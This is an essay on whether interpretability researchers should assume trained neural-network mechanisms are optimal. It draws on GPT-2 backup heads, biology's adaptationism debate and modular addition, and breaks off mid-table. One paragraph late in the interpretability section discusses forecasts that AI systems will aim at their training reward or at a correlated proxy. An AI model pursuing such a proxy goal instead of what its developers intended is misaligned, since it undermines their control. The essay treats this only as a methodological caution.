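# Should Interpretability Researchers Assume That Learned Mechanisms Are Optimal for the Training Objective?

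## What it means to assume that a learned mechanism is optimal

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the mechanisms inside it that produce its behavior. Training creates these mechanisms, without anyone designing them, by adjusting millions or billions of parameters until the network performs well on some measure. Researchers often assume, sometimes without saying so, that training finds the best mechanism for that measure, or something close to it, so that they can explain a part of the network by how it helps performance. Biologists call the same assumption about natural selection adaptationism, and they have argued over whether it is justified.

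GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can complete a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to" with "Ann". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this ability to a set of components called attention heads, including several "name mover heads" that copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the margin by which the model scored the right name above the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. The researchers picked out the eight that now influenced the output most and called them backup name movers.

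A network might have backup heads because they are useful. Training can include dropout, which switches off random units at each step, and a network with spares loses less when a part is missing. *Interpretability in the Wild* offers this as a hypothesis. Another explanation is that the recovery is a by-product of what the compensating heads already do. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the recovery to two "negative" heads, which ordinarily lower the score of names that other heads have promoted. Without the name movers, these heads attend less to the names and push them down less, so the score recovers. This explanation doesn't require training to have prepared the network for damage. The true backups work differently and are harder to explain. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) follows one that, in the intact network, already puts 0.29 of its attention on the right name but adds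 only 0.07 to the margin. Its contribution rises to 0.21 once the main name movers are removed. This head could be a spare, or it could just happen to overlap with its neighbours.

*Evolution as Explanation* (2022) distinguishes, in neuroscience, goal-based explanations, which engineers favour, from historical explanations of the process that produced a thing. It finds merit in both and criticises only the way neuroscientists conflate them. Assuming optimality lets someone infer a historical explanation from a goal-based one without examining the history.

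### How a network is trained and taken apart

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of any deep learning system. The architecture is a function f(x; θ) with adjustable numbers θ, the weights. The data are examples from a distribution that nobody knows in full. The objective, or loss, L(θ) measures how badly the network does on the data. The learning rule changes the weights a little at a time:

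θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ), the gradient, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The rule therefore starts from a random point and repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the loss on one piece of text is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the piece that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Some training increases a reward instead, and the same logic applies.

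Most current language models are transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token's position, the network keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. The layers are of two kinds. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers work on each position separately (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*). An attention layer contains several heads, which differ in how much they take from each earlier token. An MLP layer contains neurons, each of which applies a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. At the end the network turns the stream into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

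Interpretability researchers look in this machinery for features and circuits. Features are properties of the input that a person would recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes circuits as graphs of components that act on one another to produce a behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. Researchers use ablation, which means disabling a part, as with the name movers, mainly in the last two steps.

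### Four claims under one word

Someone who calls a mechanism optimal for the training objective may mean that it reaches any of four optima. The true-loss optimum is the lowest average loss that anything could achieve on the distribution the data came from. It is usually above zero because most data are partly unpredictable. The training-loss optimum is the lowest loss on the finite set of examples used in training. The architecture optimum is the lowest true loss that any setting of this network's weights can reach. The penalised optimum is the lowest total of the loss and a penalty for complexity, for instance L(θ) plus some multiple of the sum of the squared weights. Engineers often add such a penalty deliberately, but one explanation that Simon and colleagues report for why networks generalise is that training favours simple functions even without it.

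A toy case, small enough to work by hand, shows how these differ. Two sensors, A and B, each read +1 or −1, and they always agree. The label matches their reading with probability 0.9. The network sums its weighted inputs to get s and outputs 1/(1 + e^−s) as the probability that the label is +1, so a weight of 2.20 on either sensor alone gives the correct 0.9 when the sensors read +1. In one of the ten training examples, the label contradicts the sensors. The network also has an extra input for each training example, switched on only for that example, which allows it to memorise the labels.

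| Mechanism | True loss | Training loss | Sum of squared weights | True loss + 0.01 × squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A only, weight 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 4.83 | 0.373 |
| Sensor B only, weight 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 4.83 | 0.373 |
| Both sensors, 1.10 each | 0.325 | 0.325 | 2.41 | 0.349 |
| Both sensors, 1.00 each | 0.327 | 0.327 | 2.00 | 0.347 |
| Sensor A at 4.60, exception memorised | 0.470 | 0.010 | 105.6 | 1.525 |

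The top three mechanisms have exactly the same loss, both on the training set and off it. The memoriser has a much lower training loss, which larger weights would bring arbitrarily close to zero, but on new cases it is 99% confident when only 90% confidence is warranted. The weight penalty favours spreading reliance across the sensors. It also lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.88, so the optimum under the penalty no longer minimises the true loss. If the architecture could only output probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, the optimal output for that architecture would be 0.8, with a loss of 0.362, which is higher than the loss in any of the first four rows.

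Although the three mechanisms have equal loss, they behave differently if sensor A breaks and the two readings disagree. The A-reader and the B-reader then give opposite answers with equal confidence, and the network that weighs the readings equally outputs 0.5. Researchers therefore can't tell from the loss which of the three mechanisms training produced.

This also happens outside toy models with duplicate inputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares a loop of four noisy units with a one-way chain that has identical input–output behaviour at the delay tested, and proves that every looped network has such a one-way equivalent at any chosen delay. No number of trials on inputs and outputs at that delay can distinguish the loop from the chain, but recording from a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

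### Why one might make the assumption anyway

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, start from the surprising finding that networks trained only to classify objects in images, without any neural data, predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Elber-Dorozko's *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* reports that in the 2014 experiment that made this finding famous, the network's top layer predicted about 48.5% of the variance in individual neurons of a high visual area, roughly twice as much as rival models did.

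Cao and Yamins explain the match by constraint. They picture every possible setting of a system's parameters as a point on a landscape whose height is performance. If the landscape has one peak, or if all the good solutions resemble one another, then any system that does the task well must have certain features, and the task explains them. If there are many scattered peaks, the one we observe is mostly an accident of history. They argue that the difficulty of the task determines which case holds. They count task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, so A has no more solutions than B, and typically fewer. For example, a great many mechanisms can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories. They call this inverse relation between difficulty and the number of solutions the contravariance principle. It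 gives researchers a reason to drop the habit of studying the simplest version of a task first, because many different mechanisms could solve an easy task.

They also correctly call the principle a tautology. It ranks tasks by how much they constrain the possible solutions, but it doesn't specify how many remain, and even a smaller set may be enormous. They accept that whether a given task is constraining enough is an empirical question. They add that the approach should work best when a network is just large enough for its task, which makes the argument harder to apply to very large networks with spare capacity.

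There is some direct evidence of convergence. Simon and colleagues report that image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and that the internal representations of different networks grow more alike as performance improves. They also cite work from 2026 in which the apparent convergence depends heavily on the similarity measure used. The evidence therefore supports shared structure at some level of description, but doesn't show whether two networks share a mechanism in the detail that a circuit diagram requires.

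A more ambitious approach would replace such evidence with proof. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes looking for theorems about what internal structure a selection process, such as natural selection, machine learning or the pursuit of profit, will favour across a broad class of environments. This structure includes goals and world models, what they take as inputs, and how they are embedded in the underlying physical system. Wentworth's leading examples are the coherence theorems of decision theory. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. The theorems show that any strategy that is not dominated is equivalent to maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities.

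The weak point is the word "equivalent", because the theorem concerns only behaviour. It shows that an undominated system acts as if it had a utility function, not that the system contains one. Wentworth concedes that these theorems fall well short of what the programme needs, and lists whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture as an open question. In a review posted under Wentworth's essay, DragonGod added that the theorems assume complete, unchanging preferences, and that some powerful systems, such as language models with only basic training, may not be agents in the relevant sense. In any case, a theorem about optima applies to a real network only if training reaches an optimum.

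Gurnee and colleagues make a weaker assumption than optimality. They observe that natural selection did not favour organisms for being easy to understand, yet limits on energy, space and materials forced living things into recurring designs that biologists can decipher. Neural networks are also limited in their number of parameters, the kinds of non-linear step available and the size of their weights, which gives researchers grounds to expect patterns they can learn to recognise. This argument does not require any particular pattern to be the best one, and a pattern may exist because the limits narrowed the options rather than because it is optimal.

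### Grounds for doubt

The toy case showed that the best mechanism need not be unique. Researchers can also find more than one circuit for the same behaviour in a single trained network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that in small trained networks, many different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had several valid interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different but interchangeable circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. An argument that "the" circuit is optimal may therefore not refer to any single circuit.

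Gradient descent is also a local search. Each step depends on the slope of the loss at the current weights, so training may not reach a better mechanism if the loss would have to rise first, and the random initialisation can determine which minimum the network ends up in. Cao and Yamins acknowledge that optimised systems need not be optimal, and that both evolution and training can stop early or get stuck at a local optimum.

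Training also ends, and a network may still be short of the optimum when it does. Simon and colleagues describe scaling laws for large networks, in which loss on new data falls along a predictable curve as computing power, data and network size increase. A network partway along such a curve is not at the true-loss optimum, since a larger one with more training would do better. It might still be close to the best that its own architecture allows, but that is a separate claim that needs its own support.

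Elber-Dorozko raises another objection to Cao and Yamins, about the choice of task. A scientist who has never seen a light bulb might notice that it gives off heat and model it as a radiator. The model would perform well, since both devices warm up when connected to the mains, but it would miss how the bulb produces heat, because the bulb is designed to give light and the heat is a side effect. Similarly, people play chess with mechanisms that evolved for other purposes. GPT-2's training objective was to predict text of every kind, not specifically to work out who received the bag. The best mechanism for predicting all that text may handle this one sentence in a way that nobody designing for the sentence alone would choose.

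### Suggesting a hypothesis and confirming it

The assumption can still be useful. Cao and Yamins describe their approach as a "methodological adaptationism", one of several kinds of adaptationism that biologists distinguish, and as a heuristic for generating hypotheses. A researcher who asks what an ideal solution would compute gets a definite candidate to search for, and loses little if the candidate is absent.

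Treating a mechanism's usefulness as evidence that the description of it is right, or that training produced it for that use, is a separate step. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) restate the common reason for studying a model's internals, which is that many algorithms can solve any given task, so success at the task does not show which one the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and that convincing descriptions have later proved false.

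Suppose that a network shaped for robustness would have backup heads 90% of the time, and a network whose heads merely overlap would have them 60% of the time. Finding backups would then multiply the odds in favour of robustness by only 1.5. The dropout hypothesis makes a sharper prediction: the backups should shrink or disappear if the same architecture is trained on the same text without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial recovery after the removal of single heads across several sizes and families of model, so an explanation based on the training recipe has to hold for all of those models' recipes.

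Because "optimal" has four meanings, a researcher can keep calling a mechanism optimal by switching between them. If the mechanism is not the true-loss optimum, the researcher can say that it is the best the architecture allows, and if that fails, that it is the best under some penalty on complexity. With enough freedom to set the penalty afterwards, almost any mechanism can be called optimal for something. The claim is only worth testing if the researcher fixes the objective, the available options and the penalties before examining the mechanism.

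People who forecast the behaviour of AI systems make the same inference when they argue that a system will aim at the reward it was trained on because a system with that aim would earn the most reward. But a system that aims at something else would earn just as much if that thing happened to accompany the reward throughout training, as the A-reader and the B-reader do while the sensors agree. An interpretability researcher can at least check the hypothesis by examining the network, whereas a forecaster reasoning about a system that nobody has built yet has to use the argument from optimality both as the source of the hypothesis and as the evidence for it.

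## What biologists learned from asking whether traits are optimal

Biologists have tested the optimality assumption on traits for which it gives an exact prediction. To build an optimality model, a biologist specifies a goal, the available options and the drawbacks of each, then works out the best option and compares it with what an animal does. One of the most cited examples concerns how long yellow dung flies mate.

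### The dung fly's 36 minutes

*Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) describes how male flies gather at fresh cow dung, where females come to lay their eggs. A male mates with a female, stays mounted on her while she lays so that rivals cannot displace his sperm, and then searches for another. Mating lasts about 36 minutes on average.

Most females already carry sperm from earlier matings, so what a male gains depends on how much of it he displaces. Geoff Parker, who began studying the flies in the 1960s, had no genetic markers to measure this, so he irradiated some males instead, as he recounts in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*. Their sperm still fertilised eggs, but those eggs did not hatch. When a female mated with one irradiated and one normal male, the number of eggs that hatched therefore showed how the two had shared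 the paternity. On average the last male to mate fertilised over 80% of the eggs the female had yet to lay. His share rose with the time he spent mating, though each extra minute added less than the one before.

The cost of mating for longer is a later start on the next female. Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, sets out the model that Parker published in 1978. A male spent 156 minutes on average searching and guarding, so a whole cycle with c minutes of mating lasts 156 + c minutes. If g(c) is the number of eggs he fertilises in one mating, his rate over many cycles is

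R(c) = g(c) / (156 + c)

The rate is highest where its derivative is zero, which gives

g′(c) = g(c) / (156 + c)

The left side is the gain from one more minute with the present female, and the right side is the average gain per minute over the whole cycle. A male should therefore leave as soon as another minute with her would gain him less than this average. This is the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov proposed in 1976 for animals that feed on scattered patches of food. With Parker's measured curve for g, the best time was 41 minutes.

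We can use an invented but realistic curve to see how much the remaining five minutes matter. Let g(c) = G(1 − e^(−kc)), where G is the most eggs a male could fertilise in one mating and k sets how quickly the gains level off. The optimum then satisfies e^(kc) = 1 + k(156 + c), and k = 0.0635 per minute reproduces Parker's 41 minutes.

| Mating time (minutes) | Eggs fertilised, as a share of G | Whole cycle (minutes) | Rate, as a share of the best rate |
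|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 176 | 87% |
| 36 | 90% | 192 | 99.5% |
| 41 | 93% | 197 | 100% |
| 60 | 98% | 216 | 96% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 256 | 83% |

The flies mate for 12% less time than the model's optimum, but their rate on this curve is only 0.5% below the best possible. Selection would therefore only weakly favor males that mate for 41 minutes over males that mate for 36, and other influences could easily determine where in that range the average settles. A small error in the search time would not explain the gap, because 36 minutes would be the exact optimum only if searching and guarding took about 103 minutes instead of 156. Similarly, a network's loss can be very close to the minimum while its mechanism differs noticeably from the best one.

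Using the optimum to explain real flies also requires assumptions that aren't part of the curve. Rice lists an infinite population, random mating, and sons that copy their fathers' mating time exactly. None of these is true of dung flies, but they express the belief that chance and genetics would not have kept the population away from the optimum.

### Whether refining the model tests it

A later version of the model predicted 42 minutes, and allowing for the strategies of rival males hardly changed the result. Parker and Simmons then asked whether the model could explain why small males mate for longer than large ones. Small males transfer sperm more slowly, and they take longer to find and guard a female because they lose more fights, so both the benefit curve and the cycle time change with size.

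The first model of this kind assumed that incoming sperm directly pushes out the sperm already in the female's storage organs. It fitted well except for very small males, whose matings it predicted would last much longer than they did. Dissection and isotope labelling then showed that displacement is indirect. The male's sperm first enters another chamber, and movements of the female's ducts carry it into storage. Simmons and colleagues report that a simulation of this indirect transfer came close to the observed mating times for males of every natural size.

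The refined model's prediction could have failed, because the evidence for the new mechanism came from the females' anatomy, not from the mating times that the old model had got wrong. The prediction matched how mating time rises with the size of the female, though for females that a male takes over from a rival partway through laying, it was slightly steeper than the observed relation. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, likewise say that a biologist who rescues a model by changing its constraints should have some independent basis for the change.

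Virgin females are a more doubtful case. They carry no rival sperm, so gains level off sooner and the optimum falls to about 11 minutes, yet males mate with them for the usual time. If males cannot tell virgins apart, the optimum returns to about 41 minutes, since virgins make up only 3% of the females that arrive. Males may well be unable to tell, but if the only evidence is that they fail to shorten the mating, this assumption just explains away a failed prediction. Researchers can also adjust the goal. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* assumes that males optimise over a whole day and lets the best time depend on the hour and on how much sperm they have left. All these models assume that males maximise something, and comparing the models does not test that assumption.

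### The argument from spandrels

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked this way of working in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Any dome that rests on four round arches leaves tapering triangular spaces between them, which Gould and Lewontin called spandrels. The builders of St Mark's in Venice got these spaces because they put domes on arches, and artists then filled them with mosaics. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces to hold them.

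Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divide an organism into traits and invent a purpose for each. Biologists accept a story because it is plausible, and if it fails they try another of the same kind. Critics call these "just-so stories", after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was David Barash's experiment with bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked the model, and their own mates, much more the first time. Barash explained that a male has most to lose from a rival before his mate lays. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the bird was stuffed. Showing the model to other males for the first time after laying would have distinguished between the two explanations, but Barash had not tried this.

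They also argued that the present use of a structure does not show why it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* describes two precise explanations that biologists have given for the female orgasm. Donald Symons proposed that it is a by-product of selection on males. Selection for orgasm is strong in males because they don't reproduce without it, and females have it too because the tissue responsible forms in the embryo before the sexes diverge. The rival explanation is that selection acted directly on females. Elisabeth Lloyd reviewed the evidence and sided with Symons. *Copy Suppression* also gives a by-product explanation, tracing GPT-2's self-repair to heads that already did something else.

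### Whether a constraint is a rival explanation

John Maynard Smith, who brought game theory into evolutionary biology, defended optimality models, as did Parker. They replied that every such model already contains constraints, because the biologist has to specify which options are available. For example, a sensible model of how elephants escape from predators would not include flying as an option. On this view, biologists use the models to understand adaptations better, not to prove that animals are optimal, and a failed prediction can reveal a constraint they had overlooked.

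Critics accept that optimality models include constraints but object to the role the constraints play. Suppose development allows only three forms of a limb, and the best of the three spreads. Selection explains why this form exists instead of the other two, but not why only three were possible, which may be the more interesting fact.

In *Two Concepts of Constraint* (1994), the philosopher Ron Amundson distinguished two meanings of "constraint". A constraint on adaptation keeps a population from reaching a fitter state, for example because every path there leads through less fit ones. A constraint on form limits or biases which variants development can produce, whether or not any missing variant would have been fitter. In a network, a constraint on adaptation would mean that training can't reach a better mechanism because the loss would first have to rise. A constraint on form would mean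 that the architecture can't implement a mechanism, or that training from ordinary starting weights rarely produces it.

A researcher who asks only whether the fittest option won will miss many constraints on form. Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, gives the example of the biologists Reeve and Sherman, who propose to judge a constraint by imagining that the missing variant had arisen. If that variant would have lost the competition anyway, they count the constraint as irrelevant. But suppose ten mechanisms reach the same minimum loss and a network's architecture rules out nine of them. The network still reaches the optimum, so no constraint on adaptation appears, but the architecture alone explains why it has the remaining mechanism rather than one of the other nine.

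Whether such a limit counts as a cause depends partly on one's theory of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a bias towards some outcomes behaves like any other probabilistic cause, but an absolute boundary is harder to classify. It also reports Roger Sansom's proposal to compare lineages that have the constraint with lineages that lack it, to see whether their outcomes differ. For networks, this means changing the architecture while keeping the data and the objective fixed.

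The biologist Mark Olson rejects the idea of "architectural constraint" altogether. In *Spandrels and trait delimitation* (2019), Olson finds almost no biological examples of spandrels in the forty years since Gould and Lewontin's paper. The metaphor is also flawed, because the spaces in St Mark's are really pendentives, which were designed to help hold up the dome. For Olson, the remaining problem is how to divide an organism into traits. In an example by the philosopher Tim Lewens, which Novick quotes, a creature that runs on its hind legs would do best with long hind limbs and short forelimbs, but its development ties the two lengths together, and selection favours the form with long limbs. A biologist would call this a failure of optimality if they treated the forelimb as a trait, but a success if they treated limb length as a single trait. Interpretability researchers make the same choice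 when they decide whether to explain a neuron, a head or a circuit.

### Replaying evolution in bacteria

Even under the same constraints and selection, the outcome of evolution could depend on chance events along the way. Biologists can rarely check this, but an experiment that Richard Lenski started in 1988 lets them. Twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that started out nearly identical have since evolved in separate flasks of the same medium, and the laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations. The medium contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Any population that evolved the ability to eat citrate would gain a large food supply. One of the twelve did so, by generation 31,500.

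Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli*, considered two explanations for how the bacteria evolved the ability to eat citrate. The change might need a single mutation so rare that it could have occurred in any population at any time, or an ordinary mutation that works only after certain earlier ones. They thawed bacteria from different points in the successful population's history and let them evolve again. If one rare mutation were enough, the starting point would make no difference. They found no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. Later clones produced them significantly more often, so some preparatory mutation must have arisen by about generation 20,000.

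Selection favored eating citrate in all twelve flasks, but for more than 30,000 generations no population evolved the ability. That result depends on the conditions. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich reported in 2016 that when they grew *E. coli* on media where citrate was the main food, they obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, some within 12 generations. Whether citrate eating evolved depended on a population's history when selection was weak, but it evolved routinely when selection was stronger and more direct. Researchers who call a learned mechanism "contingent" should likewise state which data and which objective they are holding fixed.

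### Three kinds of adaptationism

In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (2001), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguished three views defended by people who called themselves adaptationists.

Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is powerful and present everywhere in nature, that few constraints limit the variation it works on, and that selection alone is largely enough to predict what evolves. The corresponding claim about neural networks is that the training objective and data largely determine the mechanisms a network learns, while the architecture, random starting weights and order of the examples matter little.

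Explanatory adaptationism is the view that the central question of biology is why organisms appear designed, and that selection is the main answer. The equivalent view about networks is that the central fact to explain is how well they perform, and that pressure from the training objective explains it. Someone can hold this view and still accept that most of a network's parts are accidents.

Methodological adaptationism is the advice to look for good design first, because that is the most efficient way to find out how a trait arose, even if it turns out not to be an adaptation. Cao and Yamins adopt this view, which for networks means looking for the ideal solution first. The advice can be good even where networks rarely learn the ideal solution, provided that the way they depart from it helps researchers find the actual mechanism. If most mechanisms are optimal but another method finds them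 sooner, the advice can still be bad. Lloyd recommends starting with the neutral question of which factors account for a trait, and Philip Kitcher has argued that a field may do better when its members use different methods.

The three views are logically independent, and people do accept some and reject others. The biologist Ernst Mayr, for instance, held the explanatory and methodological views but rejected the empirical one.

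Novick argues that there is nevertheless only one kind, the explanatory. The argument depends on the fact that "why did this trait evolve?" is short for many questions of the form "why this and not that?" Selection can explain why a trait outcompeted the other available variants, but not why still others were never available, and it doesn't always explain how a population got to the trait. In a case Novick takes from Mingjun Zhang, chance carries a small subpopulation across a region of low fitness, and selection then takes it up a higher peak. A model that includes only selection correctly predicts the end point but omits the chance step that made it possible.

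An empirical adaptationist can then claim only that selection answers the questions about available variants, which a biologist who studies developmental constraints can accept. An empirical adaptationist who adds that those are the questions that matter is also an explanatory adaptationist. Novick treats the methodological view the same way, since a good method for finding adaptations is a good starting point for biology as a whole only if adaptations are the main thing to find. Mayr's reply to Gould and Lewontin fits this pattern, since he said that their alternatives all involved selection somewhere and so were legitimate parts of the adaptationist programme.

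Novick openly calls this a "No True Scotsman" argument, because it counts a view as adaptationism only if it excludes the rivals. That is reasonable for understanding a historical dispute between schools, but it has less force against an interpretability researcher, who can settle for the modest claims that Novick's argument doesn't challenge. It is an empirical question whether the loss predicts this mechanism out of those that the same architecture learns in other runs. Novick's argument does apply if the researcher also claims that the loss explains the mechanism without qualification.

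### Orzack and Sober's test

Orzack and Sober tried to make the empirical view testable. They separate three claims about a trait: that selection played some role in its evolution, that it was an important cause, and that it is a sufficient explanation and the trait is locally optimal, meaning better than the available alternatives. They define adaptationism as the claim that the third holds for most traits above the molecular level.

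The test compares the predictions of a "censored" model, in which selection is the only force, with those the model would make if it also included chance, migration, mutation or genetic constraints. Selection is sufficient if adding the other causes would not significantly improve the predictions. The predictions also have to match the data quantitatively. If a model predicts 70% daughters and a wasp population has 55%, the bias is in the predicted direction, which supports the claim that selection is an important cause but not the claim that the trait is optimal.

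The predicted optimum also has to match individuals, not only their average. Suppose the best strategy for a wasp is to dig a new nest 60% of the time and enter another wasp's nest 40% of the time. If 60% of wasps always dig and the rest always enter, the population average is the same as if every wasp followed the best strategy, but no individual behaves optimally. Likewise, if six training runs in ten produce one algorithm and four produce another, an average over runs describes none of the networks.

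After looking through hundreds of studies, Orzack and Sober found two sets that met both requirements. In the first, the mix of digging and entering among digger wasps in New Hampshire did not differ significantly from the prediction, and individual wasps did not differ significantly from one another. The same model failed for a population in Michigan. The second set measured sex ratios in 12 strains of a parasitic wasp. Most strains changed their ratios in the predicted direction, but none came close to the predicted numbers, and some strains fitted better than others. Selection was therefore important, but the stronger claim of optimality failed. By this standard, the dung flies' 36 minutes cannot establish optimality, however close it is to the prediction, because it is a population average.

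They suggested that if 45 out of 50 such tests favoured optimality, biologists could accept adaptationism. The result would depend on which traits biologists chose to test, and they tend to build optimality models for traits that look well designed. Interpretability has a similar bias, because researchers publish the mechanisms they manage to understand.

The test of a single trait has also drawn objections. Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher argued that an optimality model is the wrong tool for judging whether selection was important, because that is a separate question from whether the trait is optimal. Godfrey-Smith observed that a model with more causes usually has more adjustable parts, which let it fit the data better even when the extra causes are not real. Rice denies that accurate prediction is enough for an explanation, since a model can give the right answer from assumptions that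 are false of the animal. Orzack and Sober partly anticipate this objection. They cite a mathematical result in which models with and without selection lead to the same distribution of a trait, and say that even a perfect fit would then give no reason to prefer selection.

Rice's objection is easier to answer for networks than for flies, because a researcher can look inside a network and check whether it contains the parts that the optimality model describes.

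### Estimating how optimal a system is

Orzack and Sober's test returns a verdict on each trait. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, treat optimality as a quantity to estimate. They begin with a utility function U(θ), which scores how well a system with parameters θ would perform a proposed task, and use it to define a probability for each setting of the parameters before seeing any data:

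P(θ | β) = e^(βU(θ)) / Z(β)

Here Z(β) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is zero, all settings are equally probable and the theory of optimality has no influence. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the settings with the highest utility. The value of β that makes the data most probable measures how strongly the system tends towards the optimum.

In an invented example, a mechanism can take three forms, with utilities 0, 1 and 2. Of ten networks trained from different seeds, one has the worst form, three have the middle form and six have the best. If β is zero, each form has a probability of one third. The best-fitting β is 0.83, which gives the three forms probabilities of 12%, 27% and 62% and makes the observations about seven times as probable as β = 0 does. Perfect optimality is ruled out because four of the networks lack the best form. A yes-or-no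 answer would leave out either the tendency toward better forms or these four exceptions.

Młynarski and colleagues applied the method to three sets of neural data. When data are scarce, researchers can also use the method to help estimate parameters that the measurements leave uncertain, by drawing on a well-supported theory of optimality. This assumes a degree of optimality, so the same data cannot also count as evidence for it.

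Researchers must choose the utility function themselves, and a poor choice can give a low β for a system that is excellent at something else. The estimate also depends on the range of alternatives. Adding a hundred useless mechanisms to the three in the example would make the ten networks look much closer to optimal without changing the networks themselves. The fairest comparison for a network would be with the mechanisms its architecture can form, but nobody has a complete list of those. Researchers also can't infer the cause of a high β from the value alone, because an architecture that happened to favour good solutions would produce one too.

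### What carries over to gradient descent

Natural selection acts on variants produced by mutation, and mutations arise regardless of whether they would help. Gradient descent changes the weights in a direction meant to lower the loss, so training doesn't depend on a lucky change that may take thousands of generations to appear, as it did in the bacteria. Given enough steps and a slope to follow, training should also remove inefficiencies that are too small for selection to eliminate. But the search is still local, and there may be no slope leading to a mechanism that is useless until all its parts are in place. There is also still some randomness in the starting weights and in the choice of examples for each step.

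Selection also acts on populations, which creates obstacles that ordinary training lacks. If the fittest individuals carry two different versions of a gene, two such parents pass the combination to only half of their offspring on average, so the fittest form can never spread to the whole population. Gradient descent involves no mating and no inheritance of this kind. But a population can explore several regions at once, while a training run follows a single path. Orzack and Sober require variation between individuals, which for trained models has to come from running the same recipe with many seeds.

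By-products are at least as likely in networks as in organisms. Many computations can share a single weight, so a training step that improves one also changes the others, much as the runner's forelimbs grew along with its hind limbs.

The goal is easier to identify for a network than for an animal because it is written in the training code, whereas Parker had to assume that eggs fertilised per minute was a fair stand-in for reproductive success. A researcher therefore can't rescue a failed model by revising the assumed goal, as a biologist can, but must still specify which of the four optima the claim concerns. Such large differences between evolution and training are also a reason to be careful with arguments that predict the goals of AI systems from human evolution.

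The largest practical difference between biology and interpretability is access to history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gould and Lewontin's critique rests on the premise that biologists have little access to the evolutionary past, so several histories fit the same trait. A researcher who trains a network can save checkpoints as often as storage allows, restart from any of them with the examples in a different order, and see when an outcome became settled. The researcher can also remove a suspected cause, such as dropout for the backup heads, and train again from the beginning. Training the largest language models costs too much to repeat in this way, so researchers must do most of these experiments on small networks.

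## Modular addition and the several algorithms that solve it

Researchers can judge whether training found the best mechanism only if they know what the best one is. Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which mathematicians have worked this out. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by p, written (a + b) mod p. Clocks add hours this way with p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Researchers usually make p a prime number such as 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, few enough to check them all.

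Adding angles on a circle solves modular addition. For p = 7, the numbers 0 to 6 sit around the circle 51.4° apart, with 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Those two angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. This is the correct answer, because 5 + 4 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Multiplying every angle by a whole number k from 1 to p − 1, called the frequency, can change the order of the numbers around the circle, but they still land on seven different points and the addition still works. Frequencies k and p − k give mirror-image arrangements, so there are (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, which is three for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113.

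To answer, a network gives every candidate c a score and picks the highest. With frequency k, it can use the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. For p = 7 the scores are:

| Frequency | Right answer | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
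| Sum of all three | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

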